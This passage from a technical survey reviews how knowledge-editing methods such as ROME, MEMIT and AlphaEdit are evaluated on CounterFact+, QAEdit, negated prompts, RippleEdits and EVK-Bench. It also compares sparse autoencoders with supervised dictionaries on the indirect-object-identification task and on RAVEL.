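The second step is a real test, because the keys of the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower could have been close together, and ROME passes it. But suppose a text mentions the Eiffel Tower and then the Louvre. At "Tower" the share is about 1, so the edited layer adds the value that makes the model say "Rome" to the residual stream. When the model later reaches "The Louvre is in the city of", its attention can draw on the vector at "Tower", because ROME doesn't limit that vector's use to questions about the Eiffel Tower. The neighbourhood prompts can't reveal this problem,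 because they never name the edited subject.

### CounterFact+: the same neighbours after the edited fact

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found the problem by looking at examples. After they used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt mentioned the Louvre. They call such edits "loud facts".

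CounterFact+ measures the effect by putting the edited fact in front of every neighbourhood prompt. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, to English. The original prompt about a neighbour is "The native language of Montesquieu is", and CounterFact+ adds "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" before it. The right answer is still French, and the success rule is unchanged. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer remains more probable than the edit's new answer.

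| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse on the new prompts, possibly because they tend to repeat an answer they have just read, so editing doesn't explain the whole fall. Unedited GPT-J loses 20 points, so it is fairer to compare what each method loses beyond that, which is about 5 points for constrained fine-tuning, 22 for MEMIT and 26 for ROME. MEMIT had the best specificity of the three methods on the original prompts, but constrained fine-tuning has the best on the new ones for both models.

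Constrained fine-tuning has part of that advantage because it makes weaker edits. An edit that fails on half of the reworded prompts is also less likely to affect the neighbours, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge that constrained fine-tuning generalises worse. The combined score accounts for this because it includes generalisation. A rough recalculation keeps the efficacy and generalisation rates that Meng and colleagues measured and replaces specificity with the CounterFact+ figure. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's score falls from 89.2 to about 33, and constrained fine-tuning's falls from 66.9 to about 53. On GPT-J, ROME's falls from 91.5 to roughly 60, and constrained fine-tuning's from 68.7 to roughly 61. Adding one sentence to the specificity prompts is enough to remove ROME's lead, even though the methods and edits are unchanged.

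Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also wanted to catch changes in answers other than the old and the new one. In one of their examples, the edit that moved the Louvre to Rome also made "Vatican" more likely. So they compared the whole distribution over next tokens before the edit, $P$, with the distribution after it, $P^*$:

$$NKL = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

The sum is zero if the edit changes nothing. On GPT-J, adding the edited fact to the prompts made the sum about 5 times larger for ROME, 11 times for MEMIT and 1.6 times for constrained fine-tuning. Constrained fine-tuning was again the least damaging method on GPT-J, but on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT still did very slightly less damage than constrained fine-tuning.

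CounterFact+ has its own bias, since every prompt states the edited fact just before the question, which real texts do only some of the time. But a page about Paris may well mention both the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and an edit that works only when they appear separately isn't very specific. The two sets test edits in different situations, so a fair report would give both numbers.

The unedited rows partly make up for the missing prompt baseline, because they show what happens when the prompt states the new fact. With that prompt, unedited GPT-J still gets 63 per cent of the neighbours right, compared with 79 per cent after a ROME edit when the prompt doesn't mention the edited subject. For this model, stating the fact in the prompt is therefore less specific than ROME on the original test, but far more specific than using ROME and the prompt together.

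### Where the model stores a fact and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues also used CounterFact to support their account of where the model stores facts. They ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effects. That comparison used averages over many facts, but Hase and colleagues checked it fact by fact. If causal tracing locates one fact around layer 5 and another around layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better for the first and layer 17 for the second.

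They took 652 facts that GPT-J got right, ran ROME at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved. With $p$ as the probability of the new answer,

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{after} - p_{before}}{1 - p_{before}}$$

An edit that raises the probability of the new answer from 2 to 51 per cent scores 0.5. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing result for that fact at that layer raised the figure to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit.

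The 94.7 per cent left little for the tracing result to explain, and it probably reflects mainly ROME's failure at the last layer, since ROME averaged above 96 per cent at every other layer. But the tracing result also added little for reworded prompts, where the layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variation in success and adding the tracing result raised that to 30.3 per cent.

The result may have depended on how an edit was defined. Causal tracing finds where a model carries a true fact, while a CounterFact edit inserts a false one, and these may happen in different places. Hase and colleagues therefore defined four other kinds of edit, some of them closer to what causal tracing measures, to give tracing a better chance of predicting edit success. They tried every kind with four methods, which were ROME, MEMIT, constrained fine-tuning of one layer and constrained fine-tuning of five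 layers. The last column shows the most that tracing added to the explained variation in the rewrite score for any of these methods.

| Kind of edit | What the edit should do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model give a false answer, as in CounterFact | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
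| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make it give the true answer although noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but Hase and colleagues included it because it has the same noisy input and the same goal as causal tracing. It produced the clearest link, but 3.2 points is still very little, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing result. When they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where knowing the location should help most, the maximum was again 3.2 points.

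Their tentative explanation is that an edit can override what other layers contribute. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough change in layer 6 can outweigh a fact the model picks up in layer 17. This partly agrees with Meng and colleagues, who had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. But if edits succeed at almost every layer, success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact is stored there.

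Causal tracing may still be useful for other choices, such as which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there, on average, than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, on short English prompts about simple facts, and they think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

Their choice of edits makes the negative result more convincing. They designed fact forcing to help the hypothesis they later rejected, and they printed the results for all 20 combinations of edit and method. If they had tested only error injection, a defender of causal tracing could have said they had picked the wrong kind of edit.

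## Knowledge editors tested again with free generation and harder questions

CounterFact's success rule only compares the probabilities of two answers, so an edit can pass without the model writing anything, even though users see only what the model writes. In 2025, three teams with no editor of their own to promote gave existing editors harder tests that required the model to write out its answer or recognise the new fact in another form. Most success rates fell, often by a lot, and the ranking of the editors changed with the test.

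### Teacher forcing and answers cut to length

When an edit's answer has several tokens, evaluators usually use teacher forcing. They feed the question and the correct answer into the model together and record which token the model predicts at each position of the answer. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the model's prediction at one position then has no effect on the next.

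For the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the edit's answer is "Horacio Coppola". Suppose each name is one token and the edited model's first choice is "Carlos".

1. If the model writes freely, it writes "Carlos", carries on from there and names the wrong man.
2. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator marks "Carlos" as wrong but gives the model "Horacio" to continue from. "Coppola" is now an easy guess, and the model gets it right.
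3. The score is the share of tokens that match, so the edit gets 50 per cent, although the model would never have named Coppola.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and other habits inflate the scores. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing collections: 3,610 that people typed into Google, 11,313 from trivia websites, and 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI compiled. The edits insert true answers, and they were attempted only for questions that the unedited model had got wrong, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model.

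The study scored six editing methods on three models in two ways. The usual test prompted the model with only the edit question, used teacher forcing and counted matching tokens. The realistic test put "Please answer the question" before the question and let the model generate text until a natural stopping point, such as a full stop. GPT-4o-mini then judged the whole answer.

The average success rate on QAEdit fell from 95.6 per cent in the usual test to 38.9 in the realistic one. (The abstract gives 38.5, which is the figure for Llama-2-7b-chat alone.) The average also fell on the older sets, from 95.6 to 43.8 on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 on CounterFact, so QAEdit's questions, though somewhat harder to edit, don't explain the fall.

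These averages also depend on which methods are included. Two of the six, GRACE and WISE, store their edits in a separate memory and apply them when an input seems relevant. GRACE scored at least 98 per cent on QAEdit in the usual test and under 2 per cent in the realistic one, and WISE did little better. Without these two, the realistic average on QAEdit is about 56 per cent, so the drop is much smaller but still large.

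To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions. The table shows their results in per cent, averaged over the five methods they tried in this experiment.

| How the evaluators scored the answer | Bare question | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 97.1 | 80.5 |
| Model writes freely, answer cut to the correct length, share of matching tokens | 93.1 | 61.3 |
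| Same cut answer, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 90.6 | 54.5 |
| Whole answer, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 29.8 | 34.4 |

Scores fall most in the last row, where the evaluators stop cutting the answer to the length of the correct one. They drop 61 points with the bare question and 20 with the instruction. Removing teacher forcing lowers scores by 4 points with the bare question and 19 with the instruction, where the edits are less reliable and an early mistake is more likely. Teacher forcing also fixes the answer's length, so neither problem shows up in a test that uses it.

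Edited models often give the right answer and then keep going. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which the usual test would have cut to "April 1st" and passed. Failing that answer seems fair. But another model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and the grading instructions for GPT-4o-mini include a repeated correct answer as an example of what to mark incorrect. Part of the drop in scores therefore comes from edited models failing to stop after a correct answer. This matters to users, but anyone checking whether the edit put the fact into the model should also look at the shortened answers.

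Yang and colleagues also left out of their comparison methods that put the new fact in the context, which they say may do better on these questions. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from editing weights and how much from small models and a strict judge.

Repeated editing did far more damage. After 1,000 successive edits, the average realistic score on QAEdit was between 6.5 and 12.4 per cent, depending on the model, and ROME's was 0.1 per cent on all three models. GRACE left every unrelated answer intact, but got only about 2 per cent of its edits right. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new answers, one of the simplest methods in the comparison, did best by a wide margin, averaging 40.5 per cent.

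### Edits tested with the opposite question

A model may also write the right answer only because the edit has linked a name to a word. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested for this by adding "not". They used nine editors that work broadly like ROME, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to make 2,000 edits from each of four datasets to a Llama 3 and a Qwen2.5 model. They counted an answer only if it matched the edit's target exactly.

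Each edit and each test prompt came in a positive and a negative version, which makes four pairings. The table shows how often the Llama model gave the target answer on edits from a version of CounterFact, with Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as the example.

| Edit | Test prompt | AlphaEdit | Range over nine editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… is English" | "… is" | 95.6% | 95.6–98.4% |
| "… is English" | "… is not" | 73.1% | 66.9–76.7% |
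| "… is not English" | "… is not" | 96.0% | 96.0–97.8% |
| "… is not English" | "… is" | 83.0% | 75.6–86.4% |

A model that had learned the meaning of the edit would rarely output "English" in the second and fourth rows. On the same Llama model, the figure for the second row was between 83 and 89 per cent on zsRE and between 52 and 65 per cent on MQuAKE, a set of questions that combine several facts. On the fourth dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, it never exceeded 8.2 per cent. This doesn't fit the paper's claim that every editor collapses on every dataset, although the negative edits also caused many errors there.

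The way ROME and its relatives make an edit explains a good part of this:

1. The key comes from "Darrieux", which the model reads before "is" or "is not", so it is the same in all four rows.
2. The editor searches for a value that makes the model say "English" after the edit prompt. If the prompt ends in "is not", it still searches for a value that produces "English".
3. At test time, the edited layer adds that value at "Darrieux" whatever follows. Later layers could in principle combine it with "not", but nothing in the search rewards them for doing so.

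CounterFact did not expose this problem because it has no negated prompts, not because its success rule is loose. The results in the second row look even worse under that rule, because all nine editors left the edit's answer more probable than the original answer on 91 to 96 per cent of the prompts.

Liu, Xu and colleagues give no scores for the unedited models, which weakens the second row in particular. A small model may handle "is not" badly and might well have completed the sentence with "French" even before the edit. That explanation fits the fourth row less well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Local Edits* that an unedited Llama 3 model preferred the false answer to the true one in only 6.7 per cent of CounterFact records. After an edit stating that the false answer is wrong, such as "not English", the figure by the same rule was above 92 per cent for all nine editors.

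In a second test, Liu, Xu and colleagues asked the edited model whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. MEMIT's success rate on the CounterFact edits fell from 98.2 per cent to 64.6 on Llama and from 93.4 to 37.3 on Qwen. These lower figures are probably a little too low, because they dropped a statement if the model called it true both before and after the edit, but apparently counted it as a failure if the answer changed from true to false.

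They conclude that the whole approach may rest on shortcuts, much as a few altered pixels can fool an image classifier. The evidence for shortcuts is good for this family of editors but weaker for editing in general, because they tested neither fine-tuning nor prompting, and either might also fail on negations such as "is not".

### How scoring and batch size reorder the editors

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked whether harder tests lower every method's score equally, in which case they would matter less for comparisons. They compared four editors on two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, using 2,048 examples from each of four datasets. Two of the editors, MEMIT and LoRA, change the model's weights. The other two leave the weights alone and put sentences stating the new facts in front of the question. One of these includes all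 the new facts, and the other includes only the four that a search tool finds most relevant.

Each dataset came with its own scoring method, and CounterFact is the only one of the four that works with all three. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, in per cent, with 16 edits made at once.

| Scoring method | All facts in prompt | Four retrieved facts | MEMIT | LoRA | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
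| New answer more probable than the old one | 79.4 | 80.0 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Each token of the answer is the model's top choice | 39.1 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| Answer appears in the text the model writes | 51.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first under the rule its developers chose for CounterFact, last when every token has to be the model's top choice, and third when the model has to write the answer. MEMIT's rankings are the same on GPT-2 XL, so the pattern is probably not specific to one model. These results don't show that anyone rigged the rule, which was introduced with ROME before MEMIT existed. MEMIT seems to be better at making the new answer more likely than the old one than at making the model write it.

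The number of edits made at once matters as much, because it can decide which method wins, and researchers may not notice this when they choose it. On zsRE with GPT-J, LoRA led with a single edit, the full prompt led with 16 or 64, and retrieval led with 512 or 2,048. The full prompt fell from 77.1 per cent at 64 edits to 54.9 at 512 because the facts no longer all fitted into the model's context and the software cut off the rest. LoRA's results vary partly because Pohl and colleagues had tuned it for batches of 16. Yang and colleagues found a similar reversal on QAEdit, where MEMIT did best with all its edits in one batch and fine-tuning did best with one edit at a time.

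Ranking editors by edit success also leaves out the damage they do to a model's other abilities. MEMIT changed the models least on general language tests. LoRA with larger batches damaged GPT-2 XL so badly that the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

Free generation introduces scoring errors, because the text has to be checked for the right answer. The newer datasets do this by searching for the expected string. Pohl and colleagues had people check 200 examples by hand and found that string matching can pass an answer for the wrong reason. One edit should have made the model say that Alcide De Gasperi, an Italian politician, worked in Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and, a few sentences later, that he was born in Rome, and the software counted this as a success. In another case, the model correctly answered "Lithium", but the software missed it because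 of the capital letter and passed the answer only because "lithium" appeared later in the text.

False matches became more common once the text ran past about 30 tokens, and they affected some editors more than others. Retrieval appeared to gain on the full prompt as answers got longer, but the hand check suggests that much of the gain came from false matches.

At 24 tokens, string matching agreed with the human raters on 88 to 92 per cent of the examples, depending on the dataset. Three quarters of the examples were cases where some editor's first match appeared late in the text. String matching is most likely to be wrong in these cases, so its error rate over a whole dataset should be lower. A large language model used as a judge agreed with the raters slightly more often than string matching on three datasets and equally often on the fourth. A small model agreed with them on only 63 to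 76 per cent of the examples, so replacing string matching with a model's judgement only helps if the model is good enough.

### RippleEdits and the consequences of a new fact

None of these tests checks much of what follows from an edit. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy and direct visitors to a Roman airport. Cohen and colleagues (2023) called these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and built RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits, to test for them.

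In one of its edits, the Academy Award for Best Picture belongs to the Wassoulou Empire, a nineteenth-century West African state. The table shows some of the questions that go with this edit.

| Criterion | What the test asks about | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The continent the award is part of | Africa |
| Composition | The capital of the award's country | Bissandugu |
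| Subject aliasing | The country of the "Oscar for Best Picture" | Wassoulou Empire |
| Relation specificity | An award that the Academy Award itself won (an odd question, but it is in the set) | Unchanged |

The six criteria include a second kind of composition and a check that the edit preserves the model's other knowledge. Cohen and colleagues found that the leading editors often failed to change the related facts consistently. A simple baseline that put the new fact in the prompt scored best.

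A test like this favours prompting in one way. Cohen and colleagues tested one edit at a time, so the model reads a single relevant sentence and then a question about it. Someone who has corrected a thousand facts can't count on the model seeing only the relevant one. When Pohl and colleagues ran RippleEdits on GPT-J with more edits at once, prompting's advantage disappeared quickly. The unedited model scored 54.3 per cent.

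| Edits at once | All facts in prompt | Four retrieved facts | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 72.9% | 46.3% | 57.5% |
| 16 | 47.8% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 53.7% |
| 64 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 17.7% |
| 2,048 | 39.0% | 45.3% | 46.1% | 1.8% |

With 16 edits, every method does worse than no editing. This comparison overstates the methods' failure, because some questions test whether the model still gives the correct answers it gave before editing, and the unedited model passes those by design. GPT-J also has a short context by today's standards, so a current model could probably take many more facts in its prompt before its performance dropped.

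But MEMIT's weak result hardly depends on the batch size. It scores 46 per cent with one edit, the easiest condition, and 46 per cent with 2,048. The prompt is a useful comparison even for someone who would never deploy it, because it shows that GPT-J can work out many of the consequences once it has read the new fact, so the questions aren't simply too hard for the model.

MQuAKE, built by a different team, supports the same conclusion without the complication of the old-knowledge questions. With one edit, GPT-J answered 37.7 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly using the prompt, 14.8 per cent using MEMIT and 5.0 per cent unedited. So the weight edits reach some of the consequences, but far fewer than the model can reach with the prompt. At 2,048 edits, accuracy with the prompt fell to 6.9 per cent, below MEMIT's 11.7.

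The claim that prompting beats weight editing therefore depends on testing one edit at a time, which favours prompting. The claim that MEMIT's edits mostly fail to spread to their consequences does not depend on that choice, and the failure seems real. It is less clear how far this applies to newer editors, because Pohl and colleagues tested only two methods that change weights, MEMIT and LoRA.

Cohen and colleagues say that RippleEdits covers a small fraction of possible ripple effects and goes no further than two steps from the edit. The scoring can also mislead. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which used 100 of the edits, points out that the scores on the six criteria only count edits that pass an initial check. Between 18 and 99 edits passed, depending on the method and model. A method that passes on 18 edits could get a high score because those edits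 were easy. Reporting a success rate only for concepts that have an SAE feature has the same problem.

### EVK-Bench and its companion method

In February 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested negation) introduced EVK-Bench. Like an earlier benchmark, it came with a method that does well on it. They argue that any list of test sentences covers only a little of what an edit might disturb, so EVK-Bench tests inputs that don't correspond to any sentence.

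They take a CounterFact prompt and turn it into embeddings, the vectors that stand for its tokens when they enter the model. They then add random noise to the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. The original and the edited model both receive the same noisy input, and the score compares their internal vectors at the last token:

$$ES = \cos(h_{pre}, h_{post})$$

A score of 100 per cent means the edit changed nothing there. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this score Embedding Stability, and compute a similar one, Text Stability, on ordinary sentences related to the edited fact. AlphaEdit, one of the strongest editors on CounterFact, scored between 68 and 87 on Embedding Stability and between 74 and 83 on Text Stability, depending on the model.

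Their method, EVK-Align, adds a penalty to an existing editor's search for the new value:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{edit} + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_{pre}(\cdot \mid \hat{x}) \,\|\, p_{post}(\cdot \mid \hat{x})\big)$$

The first term rewards the edit, and the second grows when the edit changes the model's next-token predictions on $\hat{x}$, a version of the edit prompt with noise in its embeddings. So the method trains for stability under nearly the same noise that the benchmark later uses to measure it. The only difference is the standard deviation, which is 0.1 or 0.2 in training and 0.3 in the test.

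One would expect this design to improve scores on EVK-Bench, but the gain was small. Adding EVK-Align to AlphaEdit raised the two scores by 0.4 to 1.8 points across three models. The better evidence for the method comes from CounterFact, which other people built. Specificity there rose by 1.9 to 2.8 points while generalisation fell by 1.1 to 1.5, which looks like a modest trade-off.

It is also unclear how to interpret a high stability score. An unedited model scores 100, so stability, like specificity, needs to be reported with an efficacy score. When the noise is small, the model may still treat the input as the Eiffel Tower. A good edit should then change the answer, as it should for a reworded question, but Embedding Stability would count the change as damage. The results hint at this conflict, since specificity rose and generalisation fell when Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the model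 with less noise, which keeps its output unchanged for inputs closer to the edited fact.

Independent evidence would have to settle two questions. The first is whether the benchmark measures anything people care about. To test this, someone could score many edited models on EVK-Bench and check whether those with low stability also give more wrong answers to ordinary questions about other facts. If they don't, the drift may be harmless.

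The other is whether EVK-Align is a better way to edit. An independent team could run it on CounterFact+, the negated prompts and QAEdit with free generation, none of which its developers used in their main comparison. The most informative comparison would be with a version of AlphaEdit that has the same penalty, computed on ordinary sentences instead of noisy embeddings, with both methods tuned with equal effort. If that version did as well, the noise would not be helping. The test questions could come from a tool like the one Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues built in *RippleBench*, which generates tests of side effects for any editing task, so that neither side would have written them.

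## Swapping names in GPT-2 and facts in RAVEL: edits fixed by known variables

Casper asked for edits that nobody had chosen by looking at an SAE's features. Such edits can come from long lists of facts, or from tasks simple enough to describe with a few variables, such as who receives a gift in a sentence or which country a city is in. In these tasks, each method has to change one variable and leave the others alone. The variables determine the edits before anyone trains an SAE. Researchers who know the variables' values can also work out how well such an edit could go and compare the SAE's results with that.

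### One sentence and its three attributes

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, usually continues with "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Three attributes describe every prompt of this kind, and each defines a type of edit.

| Attribute | Example of an edit | Prompt the edited model should behave as if it had read |
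|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Mary becomes Mike | "When Mike and John went to the store, John gave a book to" |
| Repeated name | John becomes Alex | "When Mary and Alex went to the store, Alex gave a book to" |
| Order | The recipient moves from first to second | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to" |

The attributes come from a 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues, which traced how GPT-2 small solves the task using its attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and where it stands. Later heads use this to ignore the repeated name and copy the other one to the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda based their edits on this account in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They also tried other sets of attributes, which did no better.

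### A feature dictionary made from labels

Makelov and colleagues used the attribute labels to make a rival to the SAE's dictionary, with one vector for every value of every attribute. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{rec=Mary} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid rec = Mary] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

This is close to the difference-in-means direction, except that the comparison group is the whole set of prompts. The names and their order vary independently, so the other two attributes average out. Adding up the three vectors that apply to a prompt gives an approximation of its activation:

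$$\hat{a} = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{rec} + u_{rep} + u_{order}$$

An edit swaps one vector for another:

$$a_{new} = a - u_{rec=Mary} + u_{rec=Mike}$$

To check the edit, Makelov and colleagues ran the model on the real prompt about Mike, copied the activations from that run into the run about Mary, and noted which word the model predicted. The edit succeeds if it makes the model predict the same word. They edited all the heads in a group with the same function together, because a single head has little effect.

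Supervised edits that changed the recipient or the order matched the copied activations more than 80 per cent of the time. Edits to the repeated name were a poor test because the right answer is "Mary" whether the other person is John or Alex, and the unedited model already predicted correctly in most cases.

The supervised dictionary serves as a ceiling for the SAE's performance. Without it, an SAE success rate of, say, 60 per cent on the edits could mean either that the SAE is weak or that no edit at that place in the model would do better.

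### Three tests against the ceiling

The first test, approximation, replaces the activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them and checks whether the model can still do the task. It measures the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the recipient minus that of the repeated name. This averages about 3.3 in the unedited model, so a reconstruction that leaves it at 2.64 scores 0.8. Makelov and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, removing the reconstruction and leaving only the average activation and the error. If the model can still distinguish Mary from John, the dictionary has missed something the model uses. Neither version of the test depends on which attributes the researchers picked.

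**Sparse control.** An SAE may have no single feature for "the recipient is Mary", and it would be unfair to fail it for dividing up the information differently. The test therefore allows any features, as long as there are few of them. Let $a_s$ be the activation on the original prompt and $a_t$ the activation on the target prompt. The edit may remove a set $R$ of the features active on the original and add a set $A$ of those active on the target, at most $k$ in total, so as to minimise

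$$\Big\| a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i u_i - a_t \Big\|$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the features' activations on the two prompts. Checking every combination would take too long, so a greedy search picks the features.

An edit with a small $k$ can still be imprecise. An SAE with roughly 100,000 features could have a separate feature for every combination of recipient, repeated name and order. Swapping one feature would then turn Mary into Mike perfectly, but it would also overwrite everything else, because the SAE would not have separated the three variables. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

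**Interpretation** concerns whether a feature's apparent meaning matches what it does. A feature is a good match for "the recipient is Mary" if most prompts that activate it have Mary as the recipient, and it activates on most prompts with Mary as the recipient. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two proportions. Makelov and colleagues then repeated the edits using only the features with the highest F1 scores for the values they wanted to change.

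They trained one group of SAEs on activations from the name-swapping prompts and another on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The edit used as the ceiling removed only one vector and added one.

| Test | SAEs trained on the task | SAEs trained on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Clearly below the ceiling, but usable | Worse |
| Sparse control | Changed the order, and to a small extent the recipient, with up to six features | Often needed 32 or more features, and sometimes discarded nearly the whole reconstruction |
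| Interpretation | Many features with high F1 scores, and edits limited to them did almost as well | Many features with high F1 scores, but edits still needed a lot of them |

As a check, they also trained SAEs on the task whose directions stayed random throughout training. The ordinary task SAEs did much better than these, so they had learned something useful. But the SAEs trained on general text did no better at control than the random ones. This is more worrying for most users, because the SAEs people download and steer with are usually trained on general text.

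Because the attributes were fixed in advance, Makelov and colleagues could also see which ones the SAEs missed. In one attention head both names are present, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Over a wide range of training settings, the task SAEs found features there for many recipients but few repeated names. The recipient vectors were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. A researcher who started by browsing the features would have seen good ones for Mary and Mike as recipients and had no reason to look for the missing repeated names.

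### Better SAEs on the same test

According to a footnote in the 2024 paper, its SAEs hadn't been tuned exhaustively, and much better results might be possible. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did get much better results in the final version of the paper, for which they tried two newer SAE designs. A gated SAE decides separately whether a feature is active and how active it is. A top-k SAE keeps only the $k$ most active features and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on feature activity. The researchers also chose more carefully which trained SAEs to use for editing.

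Each edit could remove only one feature and add one, the same limit used for the ceiling. The original type of SAE was still markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs, and especially top-k SAEs, came close to it, mainly when the search could use any feature and less so when it had to choose features by F1 score. The 2024 abstract called SAEs "less successful than supervised features in controlling the model", while the 2025 abstract calls the newer types competitive.

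The task and the ceiling hadn't changed, so the first result largely reflected one type of SAE with modest tuning. Anyone who had cited it as a limit of SAEs in general would have been proved wrong within a year. A ceiling shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how much of the shortfall is due to the method and how much to the effort put into it.

The improved result has its own limits. The SAEs that came close had trained on the name-swapping prompts, where little varies apart from the three attributes, which helped them a lot even without labels. The top-k SAEs also kept exactly three features active, because the supervised dictionary has three. A downloaded SAE trained on web text has neither advantage. Both kinds of edit also choose from the features that are active on the target prompt, which the researcher has to write first. Writing that prompt is much harder for a request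 like "be more honest" than for a sentence about Mary and Mike, where it is easy.

### Moving Paris to Japan and leaving its language alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to facts. It covers five kinds of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with at least four attributes. A city, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The method under test has to find the part of the activation that carries only one attribute.

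Suppose the edit is to put Paris in Japan while its people go on speaking French. RAVEL makes the change with an interchange intervention, which takes a piece of the activation from a run on another input:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city". At the last token of "Tokyo", record the values of the features that, according to the method, carry the country.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of". At the last token of "Paris", replace the values of those features with Tokyo's, leave the others as they were, and let the model continue. It should answer "Japan".
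3. Make the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak". It should still answer "French".

The new value is one the model computed for Tokyo, whereas steering can push the activation to values that no text would produce. There is also no steering strength to set.

The cause score is the share of cases in which the edited attribute takes the other city's value. The isolation score is the share in which the remaining attributes keep their old values. For an attribute $A$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$, a city $E$ and another city $E'$,

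$$\text{Cause}(A) = P\big(\text{answer about } A = A_{E'}\big)$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A} P\big(\text{answer about } B = B_E\big)$$

and the overall score, called Disentangle, is the average of the two. If the country changes in 80 per cent of cases and the other five attributes survive in 60 per cent, the score is 70.

Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama 2 7B, using entities and prompts that the model handled well. They kept a quarter of the entities for one final test and a quarter of the prompt templates for another, so a method couldn't succeed by memorising its training examples. The table gives the overall score in per cent for six of the methods.

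| Method | Use of labels | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | To choose features | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | To choose features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Mask over neurons | To learn which neurons to swap | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | To learn directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | To learn directions | 60.1 | 65.6 |

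DAS is the supervised method that later work uses as a ceiling. It learns a small set of orthogonal directions, the rows of a matrix $W$, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$h_{new} = h - W^\top W h + W^\top W h'$$

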